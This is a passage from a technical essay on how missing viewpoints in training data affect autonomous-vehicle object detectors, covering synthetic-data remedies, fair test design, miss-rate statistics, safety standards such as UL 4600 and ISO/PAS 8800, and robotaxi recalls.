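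Dream4Drive, the team's own method, inserts 3D objects into video and uses a generator to add realistic shadows and reflections. Its gain in the table is only 0.3 points. At a higher image resolution, it raised mAP by 4.6 points with standard training and by 1.4 points when training was two or three times as long. Much of the 4.6-point gain therefore disappears with longer training on real images. With triple-length training, pasting in the same objects without the generator did not raise mAP. The high-resolution improvement was mostly on large vehicles such as buses and trucks, so bicycle detection may have improved less.

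Zeng and colleagues also varied where they inserted objects. Inserting them to the left of the recording car gave an mAP of 40.2%, compared with 39.8% to the right. They suggest that most vehicles in nuScenes are on the left, so better detection there raises the test score more. If so, their test has the same weakness as the one with randomly turned bicycles, because filling a gap in the training data raises the score little when the test set has the same gap.

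*SynthDrive* (2025) reports that adding 20% synthetic data to nuScenes raised mAP by 2.1% and the score for motorcycles by 4.0%. This fits the idea that synthetic images help most with classes that have few real examples. A score for all motorcycles can't show whether the gain came from new viewpoints or just from more motorcycles.

### Generators with the same gap

An image generator learns from photographs too, so it may lack the view that a team wants it to supply. *Structural Energy-Guided Sampling for View-Consistent Text-to-3D* (2025) tested this with a program that builds 3D objects from an image generator's output. The program requested views evenly from all directions, but when a classifier sorted the generator's images into front, side and back views, there were too many front views and too few of the others. *Structural Energy Guidance for View-Consistent Text-to-3D Generation*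 (2026) links this to LAION-2B, a huge collection of web images, and presents preliminary evidence that its viewpoints are unbalanced.

A bias towards front views would suit the dog example, but bicycles may have the opposite bias, as they do in VOC. Before relying on a generator, a team should count the views it produces for each class.

Requesting a view in a text prompt is an unreliable way to get it from an image generator. When *OrientDream* (2024) added phrases such as "front view" and "side view" to a generator's prompts, the objects still appeared in various orientations. Generators that it trained on images with measured angles followed the requested direction much better. However, that training requires images of the missing view, or 3D models to render them from.

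If a generator produces a different view from the one requested, the label is wrong. Suppose a team requests 1,000 head-on bicycles and 300 come out side-on. The labels will show 1,000 new head-on views, but there are only 700. If the program also draws each box to fit a head-on bicycle, training pushes the detector toward boxes that cut off most of a side-on bicycle.

Generators that work from a layout of boxes can make this mistake as well. Zanjani and colleagues warn that such a generator may leave an object out or draw it in the wrong position or pose. When they added MagicDrive's images to the real ones, AP for bicycles fell from 28.0% to 23.0% with a single-camera detector. They blame the generator's low resolution and its occasional failure to follow the layout. Developers can check a sample of the generated images by drawing the labelled boxes over them, or can run a separate detector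 on the images and discard those where its detections disagree with the labels. The second check may also discard correct images of the missing view if the detector doesn't recognise objects from that view.

Research in robotics shows that the benefit of generated views can depend heavily on the generator. *InfiNoVA* (2026) tested robot arms that had learned four tasks from a single camera position. They succeeded in 65.3% of attempts with the camera in that position and 7.5% with it in random positions. Training on generated views recovered about 57% of the loss, while training on views from an older generator recovered none. However, a robot on a table is a much simpler setting than a road.

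### Gains that cost accuracy elsewhere

Filling a gap can make a detector worse at something else, because extra images of one kind reduce the influence of the others. Parallel Domain's experiments show this for object classes. In one experiment, the company replaced half of the real nuImages training images with an equal number of synthetic ones that contained many more cyclists. AP rose from 39.5% to 45.7% for cyclists, but fell from 83.2% to 80.0% for cars and from 70.4% to 66.3% for pedestrians.

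Keeping all the real images avoided most of this loss. When the company added the synthetic images to the full real set, AP for cyclists rose to 52.1% and AP for cars fell by only 0.3 points. Reweighting the real images alone gave a higher cyclist AP of 57.2%, and combining both methods gave 64.4%. These results come from a vendor testing its own product, and they don't separate cyclists by direction.

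*DR.CPO* had a similar problem with lidar. It worked very well for pedestrians and cyclists but less well for cars, and inserting more cars in each scene shifted the balance. A team adding missing viewpoints can check for this problem by scoring the detector on every viewing direction before and after the change. If recall rises by 20 points on head-on bicycles and falls by 1 point on side views, the detector could still miss more bicycles overall if side views are far more common. Whether that is acceptable depends on which misses are more likely to cause a crash.

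### Finding more real examples

The most direct way to fill in a missing view is to search existing recordings for it. *Inside Uber ATG's Data Mining Operation* (Uber, 2020) describes how the division that had run the Tempe test car searched its recordings for people crossing the road. Its cars drove 312 miles in 26 hours around a small neighbourhood. A program looked for every pedestrian who entered a traffic lane and left it on another side of the street. It found 2,404 crossings and recorded each person's speed, the width of the road and other measurements. Engineers could then pick out unusual crossings, such as someone running or walking very slowly.

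Uber pointed out that most of the driving in the sample took place on weekdays between 9 am and 3 pm, and that the sample contained no crossings at night or at weekends. The sample would therefore have excluded Herzberg's crossing, which was on a Sunday night. The program also searched the detector's output, so it could not find pedestrians the detector had missed or labelled as something else.

Collecting rare cases takes a lot of driving. If one in 1,000 people crossing were pushing a bicycle, the 312 miles would contain two or three of them. Collecting 200 would take about 26,000 miles, or 2,200 hours at the same speed. A fleet of 100 cars could do this in 22 hours, but only if the software on each car could detect which cases to save.

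Active learning chooses which recordings to label. A team trains a detector, runs it on unlabelled images, sends the images it is least certain about to annotators, and trains again. A common measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the detector's confidence that an object is a bicycle. Entropy is 1 at p = 0.5, 0.81 at p = 0.25 and 0.08 at p = 0.01. The method would therefore pick out an oncoming bicycle that scores 0.25, but might never select one that scores 0.01. Active learning can help with views that a detector half recognises. For views it misses completely, the team needs another signal, such as a lidar object with no matching camera detection.

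If the recordings don't contain the view, a team can stage it. Cyclists can ride towards a test car on a closed road, at chosen distances and in different light, while measuring equipment on the bicycles records the exact angle. The team should use many bicycles and riders, because when Alcorn and colleagues trained AlexNet on unusual views of a few objects, it learned little about new ones. If all the head-on bicycles appear on the same test track, the detector may learn to associate head-on bicycles with that track's tarmac. Recording in several places, and including side-on bicycles and empty road from each, reduces that risk.

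Dogs are harder to stage than bicycles because people can't control exactly which way a dog faces. Filming many dogs walking freely around a parked car would give a mixture of viewpoints and poses, and annotators could select the missing ones.

Photographs from the web are another source. *On the safety of vulnerable road users by cyclist orientation detection* added them to its collection of cyclist images. Such photographs may differ from a car's images in camera height, lens and distance, but they show real bicycles. They may also be better for training than generated images. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) found that training on relevant real photographs retrieved from an image generator's own training data gave significantly higher accuracy than training on the generator's output. The paper attributes the difference to visual flaws and content errors in the generated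 images.

### A fair test of a remedy

Synthetic data can inherit biases and labelling errors from its sources, so *Controllable Multi-Object Insertion for Detection Data Augmentation* (2026) recommends using real data to test detectors trained on synthetic data. When the synthetic data fills in a missing viewpoint, the real test data must include enough examples from that viewpoint.

A team could start with a dataset that contains many head-on bicycles with measured angles. It would set aside all those within 20° of head-on, put half of the individual bicycles in a test set and keep the other half in reserve. The remaining data then has a known gap. If the detector starts from pretrained weights, the team should check whether the pretraining images contain head-on bicycles, or train from scratch as well. It could then train five detectors:

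- one on the remaining data alone
- one on the remaining data with its rarest views reweighted
- one with 1,000 extra images of ordinary traffic
- one with 1,000 synthetic images of head-on bicycles
- one with 1,000 real images of head-on bicycles from the reserve

All five detectors should train for the same number of steps. The one trained with extra images of ordinary traffic shows how much improvement comes from more data alone. The one trained with real images of head-on bicycles shows how much the synthetic images could achieve at best.

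If those two detectors and the synthetic one find shares s_ordinary, s_real and s_synthetic of the head-on bicycles in the test set, the share of the gap that the synthetic images close is

G = (s_synthetic − s_ordinary) / (s_real − s_ordinary)

If recall is 40% with added images of ordinary traffic, 55% with synthetic images and 85% with real ones, G is 15/45, or 33%. Comparing the synthetic detector only with the one trained on the remaining data could make the synthetic images look more useful than they are. If that detector's recall were 35%, the apparent gain would be 20 points, but 5 of those would come from having more images.

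The team should set all the detectors to produce the same number of false alarms, so that their recalls are comparable. It should also test them on the other views and classes to see whether accuracy fell there. With 400 different head-on bicycles in the test set, a recall near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Training each detector several times from different random starting points would show how much the results vary by chance.

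*SynGallery* (2026) trained networks to recognise individual paintings, always on 12,403 images. Replacing studio photographs with renderings that showed the paintings from several viewpoints raised the score from 67.2 to 73.5. The gain can't come from having more images, because the number stayed the same. Paintings are flat, though, so rendering them from another angle doesn't require inventing a hidden side.

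The test could also give each remedy the same amount of money. If one staged photograph costs as much as 100 renderings, a team may want to compare 100 photographs with 10,000 renderings. Repeating the test with 20, 100, 500 and 1,000 images would show how quickly recall rises with each remedy, and when adding more images of head-on bicycles stops helping much.

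## How much coverage is enough to drive on public roads?

To show that a detector is safe enough for public roads, developers need evidence of how often it misses objects, particularly where a miss could injure someone. A count of training images doesn't provide this. Testing every combination of object type and viewpoint separately takes more tests than most teams could run. Weighting the combinations by risk reduces the number of tests, but a detector can then pass even if it fails to detect objects from a rare viewpoint. Published guidance mostly leaves the choice of minimum coverage to developers, who have to justify it.

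### What a test without misses shows

Suppose a detector finds all *n* bicycles in a test. If its true miss rate is *m* and the trials are independent, it had a chance of (1 − m)ⁿ of doing so. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a detector misses none of the n bicycles in a test, a developer can claim with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below about 3/n, where the 3 comes from −ln 0.05 = 2.996. Detecting all of 300 bicycles therefore supports a claim of a miss rate below about 1%. If the detector misses one, the same claim requires about 473 bicycles.

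The number of test bicycles needed doesn't depend on the size of the training set, so a detector trained on a million bicycles needs the same 300 test bicycles as one trained on a thousand. The result also applies only to bicycles like those in the test, so testing on 300 side views doesn't show how well the detector recognizes bicycles from the front.

Testing each of the 576 bicycle cells described earlier would take 576 × 300 = 172,800 trials, and chance would still affect many of the results. A detector that missed exactly 1% of bicycles in every cell would pass in about 28 cells. One that missed only 1 in 1,000 would have at least one miss in about 149 cells. To be 95% confident about all the cells at once, a team would need about 930 trials in each, or about 536,000 in total.

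### Why frames are not trials

Video seems to supply trials cheaply, but a detector that misses a cyclist in one frame will probably miss the same cyclist in the next. A common correction divides the number of frames by a factor that depends on how similar they are:

n_eff = n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here *k* is the number of frames per encounter and ρ is the correlation between results within an encounter. If 300 frames show ten cyclists for 30 frames each and ρ is 0.8, the frames are equivalent to about 12 independent trials. With no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate is then about 21%, compared with 1% if all 300 frames were independent.

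Splitting a video between training and test data is also a problem, because the same cyclists then appear in both. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the common ways datasets fail to be independent, along with taking all the data from the same streets, weather and traffic.

A detector can meet a per-frame safety requirement and still fail completely in some cases. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, derives such a requirement for an imaginary stop-sign detector. The developer first decides how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, then uses the number of signs on those miles to work out an acceptable miss rate per sign. Each sign appears in many frames, so the final requirement is that the detector finds stop signs in 95% of the frames in which one is within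 80 m.

A detector could meet that requirement by finding 19 signs out of 20 in every frame and never finding the twentieth. If the car passed 100 signs in 1,000 miles, the detector would miss about five of them completely. The missed signs might be the ones at unusual angles. A developer can rule this out by also counting the signs that the detector never found in time to stop.

Hawkins then combines the requirements into a minimum mAP of 0.90. The bicycle detector described earlier, which found every profile view in the VOC counts and no front or rear views, would pass with an AP of 0.91. The example also requires the score to hold across rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. But this list, which Hawkins calls simplified, leaves out the camera's angle to the sign.

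### Weighting cells by exposure and harm

Some cells matter much more than others. The risk from missed objects can be written as

R = Σ e_c m_c h_c

where, for each cell *c*, e_c is the number of encounters per million kilometres, m_c is the miss rate and h_c is the chance that a miss leads to a serious collision. A team can choose its test encounters so that each cell's share of the test matches its share of Σ e_c h_c. The 3/n bound then applies to the risk-weighted miss rate as a whole. With 300 encounters and no misses, that rate is below 1% regardless of the number of cells.

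The table shows an invented example with three cells.

| Bicycle cell | Encounters per million km | Serious collisions per 10,000 misses | Share of risk weight | Trials out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side view, day | 7,500 | 2 | 75% | 225 |
| Front view, day | 2,000 | 2 | 20% | 60 |
| Front view, night | 100 | 10 | 5% | 15 |

A random sample of 300 encounters from ordinary driving would contain only about three front views at night. Weighting the sample toward views where a missed detection does more harm raises that to 15.

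In this example, Σ e_c h_c is 2.0, so there would be 2.0 serious collisions per million kilometres if the detector missed every bicycle. To show that there would be fewer than one per billion kilometres, the team must show that the weighted miss rate is below 0.05%. That takes 6,000 encounters without a miss, including 300 front views at night, which is a large but feasible test.

The weighted test needs fewer trials because it doesn't provide a separate guarantee for each cell. A cell with 0.2% of the weight has a 55% chance of not appearing among 300 trials. The detector could miss every bicycle in that cell and still have a weighted miss rate below 1%. The total risk might be acceptable even if nearly all of it fell on one group, such as people who push bicycles across unlit roads. A developer can require a minimum number of trials for every cell in which a miss could kill someone, but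 this makes the test larger.

The weights also have to be right. If a team estimates exposure from its own detector's output and the detector misses oncoming cyclists, the team will underestimate how common they are and give them too little weight in the test. In the table, increasing front views at night from 100 encounters to 1,000 raises their share of the risk from 5% to 34%. The harm figures change with the car's speed, brakes and backup systems.

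Another difficulty is that a retrained detector may fail on views that the old version handled. Abbaspour and colleagues call this the principle that changing anything changes everything. If the team retrains the detector on bicycles it missed in the test, those bicycles can no longer serve as independent trials. In *AMLAS*, the University of York's guidance on machine-learning safety, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) therefore advise hiding the final verification data from the developers. A separate team collects it and looks for realistic ways to make the model fail.

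### What standards and guidance require

Four of the documents most relevant to coverage ask developers to justify their data, but they approach the task differently.

ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when a system works as built but its intended function is inadequate, such as when a detector with no broken parts misses an oncoming bicycle. According to *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026), the standard addresses how to define coverage criteria and measure coverage. UL Solutions, a certification company, gives an example of a question that such an analysis raises. If camera images blur at 60 miles per hour and the training data contains no such images, should the developer retrain the model or use another sensor?

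ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO, 2024), aims to support an argument that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. As Hawkins explains, developers have to identify shortcomings in a dataset that could break a safety requirement and specify how to prevent or reduce them. They also have to report known weaknesses, and the conditions in which they occur, to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle. A team that knew its detector detected bicycles poorly from head-on would have to tell the people designing the brakes and backup systems.

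Hawkins's requirement for complete data is that samples represent "each viable combination" of the listed features. For the stop-sign example, the six features alone give

4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728

combinations, or 74,304 across the 43 types of sign. Some are impossible in practice, but the dataset has only about 52,000 images, less than one for each. Hawkins describes filling a shortage of heavy rain with synthetic images and checking a sample of them. The figures of 95%, 80 m and 0.90 belong to this example and are not limits for every detector.

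The UL 4600 standard covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. Vehicle developers write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe for a given use in a given environment. According to UL's summary of the current edition (UL, 2023), the standard explicitly covers the effects of incomplete or biased training data. Developers may exclude a difficult condition from the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the vehicle is meant to drive, but they must then argue that the exclusion is safe. For example, a vehicle not meant for snow still has to cope with unexpected snow. Excluding oncoming bicycles from a city robotaxi's ODD would be very hard to justify.

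UL's *Intent and key principles* states that UL 4600 sets neither pass/fail criteria nor acceptable levels of risk. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) reports that a draft of the standard required developers to state rates of missed and false detections but did not prescribe how to test them. The safety case defines what counts as acceptable, and *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that this gives its writers considerable freedom. That paper also notes that UL 4600 strongly recommends adding up the total risk. Exposure weighting does this for missed objects, and either total can hide a concentrated danger.

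York's guidance is the most explicit about combinations. Hawkins and colleagues require developers to choose measurable features of the conditions in which the system will operate, and to specify how fully the data must cover them. Their road-sign example has 43 signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of occlusion, which makes 16,856 combinations. Testing each one 300 times would take about 5 million trials. They accept that most practical systems can't cover every combination, and ask developers to identify the missing ones and explain why these gaps do not make the system unsafe.

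The same guidance discusses an open dataset of pedestrians at road crossings. The dataset includes a wide range of poses but a limited range of crossings, so a developer using it may have to explain why it suits the roads where the vehicle will drive. A dataset that showed bicycles in every kind of weather but only in profile would need a similar justification, which would probably be hard to write because cars meet oncoming cyclists every day.

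A dataset can meet a requirement and still be missing viewpoints. One of the sample requirements in Abbaspour and colleagues is at least 10,000 fully annotated images, which 10,000 annotated images of bicycles in profile would meet. The researchers define completeness more broadly, as covering the input space and safety-critical situations, so a team following them would need further requirements. One could be 500 different bicycles seen from within 10° of head-on, a third of them at night.

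Some guidance recommends variety without proposing a count. In *2.3.1 Sufficiency of training*, Gadd and Martini describe recording with one vehicle at five sites in England and Scotland, from central London to off-road tracks. One site was the New Forest, where horses and cattle roam freely. Recordings like these would show animals from more directions than a city dataset with hardly any animals, but the number of sites isn't enough to determine which ones.

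### Does a car have to recognise what it avoids?

Engineers can reply that a car doesn't need to know an object is a bicycle to avoid it. If another part of the system detects something solid in the way, the car can brake. Hawkins and colleagues allow for this argument in their guidance, noting that backup components that don't use machine learning may reduce the burden of proof for the detector. How much they reduce it depends on whether they work on the views that the detector misses.

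**Class-agnostic obstacle detection** finds that something occupies space without identifying it. A simple lidar version estimates the road surface, removes the points that lie on it and groups the remaining points by distance. It treats any group with enough points as an obstacle. The method needs no training pictures of bicycles, so it can catch an object that the detector has labelled wrongly or missed.

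Viewpoint still affects the result, because an object seen head-on returns fewer lidar points. With the beam spacing used in the earlier examples, a dog 40 m away returns about 10 points from the side and 3 from the front, if it is treated as a solid block 50 cm tall, 80 cm long and 25 cm wide. If the software ignores groups of fewer than five points to avoid false alarms, it detects the dog only from the side. At 20 m, the front view returns about 13 points, but the car has much less room to brake.

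Occupancy prediction divides the space around the car into small cubes and estimates whether each one is occupied. Many versions also estimate how the contents are moving. Developers can train an occupancy network on lidar recordings, which show where surfaces are without anyone naming the objects. The network can therefore mark an oncoming bicycle as occupied space even if the object detector can't confidently identify it. But a network that predicts occupancy from camera images still learns from examples, and if those rarely include head-on bicycles, it may place the bicycle at the wrong distance or mark its space as empty.

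Sensor fusion combines cameras, lidar and radar. If a camera system and a lidar system each miss 10% of head-on bicycles, and their misses are independent, both miss the same bicycle only 1% of the time. More generally, with an equal miss rate *p* and a correlation ρ between misses, the joint rate is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two sensors each miss 10% of objects and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both sensors miss the same object 5.5% of the time. Such a correlation is plausible for bicycles seen head-on, which are hard for both sensors to detect. The risk also depends on how the system combines its sensors. If a single network processes all the sensor data together, gaps in the training data can weaken its response even when one sensor has a clear signal. Separate systems that can each report an obstacle avoid this problem but produce more false alarms.

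An independent emergency braking system can brake for an imminent collision even if the main software plans to continue. It usually acts late, because braking hard for a harmless object is also dangerous. If it brakes at 9 m/s² one second before the car would reach a stationary object, and the brakes reach full force instantly, a car travelling at 50 km/h stops about 3 m short. At 72 km/h, the car hits the object at about 23 km/h. Such a system can prevent or soften a collision when the main software mislabels an object, but only if it's switched on, and Volvo's system was off in the Tempe crash.

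### When the class still matters

For a stationary object in its lane, the car usually needs to know only the object's position and size. For an object beside the lane, the car also has to judge where it might go. Suppose something about 60 cm tall is standing still, 2 m from the car's path. A litter bin will stay there. A child who starts walking at 1.4 m/s reaches the path in 1.4 seconds, and a dog running at 8 m/s reaches it in 0.25 seconds.

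The car can't use measured speed to tell a dog from a bin or a bag, because all three are stationary at first. At 50 km/h, it covers about 3.5 m in a quarter of a second and needs about 11 m to stop, so it has to slow down before the dog moves. If it slowed down for every unidentified object near the road, it would also brake for bins and bags, and Hawkins notes that unexpected stops increase the risk of rear-end collisions.

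An object's orientation can matter as well as its class. A cyclist waiting at a junction and facing the road may be about to enter it, while one facing away probably isn't. An obstacle detector that reports only occupied space doesn't give the planning software this information. Tests of driving behaviour may not expose this limitation. *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* (2023) finds that the structured descriptions of traffic used to generate test scenarios focus on driving behaviour and don't explicitly consider classification.

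A backup therefore has to be tested on the objects that the detector misses. If the detector misses 10% of head-on bicycles and the backup finds all of 300 such misses, the backup's own miss rate on them is below about 1%, and the combined miss rate is below about 0.1%. But collecting 300 misses from a random sample takes about 3,000 head-on bicycles, as many as a direct test of the combined system would need to show a miss rate below about 0.1%. Staging the views that the detector is known to miss would reduce the number of bicycles needed, if the staged bicycles resemble those on the road.

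### Evidence from robotaxis

Collisions and safety recalls show that robotaxis still have trouble with some unusual objects, but the public accounts rarely include enough detail to trace a failure to training data. Two recalls by Waymo concern problems close to those above. In December 2023, two of its cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck while a tow truck was pulling it backwards at an angle across two lanes. Waymo recalled the software in February 2024. It said that the software had wrongly predicted the pickup's motion because the two trucks were oriented differently. The vehicles were familiar but their arrangement was unusual, and detecting the pickup was not enough without correctly predicting its motion. Waymo did not attribute the error to a missing view in the training data.

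In May 2025, Waymo announced a recall of about 1,200 vehicles after collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. A chain is hard to detect for a system that looks for occupied space, because it is thin and may return very few lidar points. But the recall doesn't establish that viewpoint or a shortage of training examples caused the collisions.

Collisions with cyclists and dogs can have causes other than gaps in training data. After one of its cars hit a cyclist in San Francisco in February 2024, Waymo said that a truck had hidden the cyclist until shortly before the impact. After a car killed a dog there in May 2023, the company said that its system had identified the dog but could not avoid it. If Waymo's accounts are accurate, more training images of cyclists or dogs would not by themselves have prevented either collision. Another Waymo car hit an unleashed dog in the city in November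 2025, but the collision alone doesn't show whether the detector missed the dog, mislabelled it or detected it too late.

The reports that companies must file seldom contain enough detail to decide whether coverage is sufficient. In *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) explain that mandatory reports in Europe and the United States rarely capture the underlying causes of dangerous events. Even the most comprehensive crash datasets lack details such as the exact time, the speed at impact and a continuous record of movement. The team interviewed twelve employees of autonomous vehicle companies, who regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. Crash data can also reveal how a company's models work, which makes sharing it difficult even within the company.

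To attribute a collision to a missing view, investigators would need the object's direction relative to each sensor and the detector's output in the last few seconds before the collision. They would also need a retraining test like the one proposed for the Tempe crash. A crash report that records only the date, the vehicle and the injuries includes none of this evidence.
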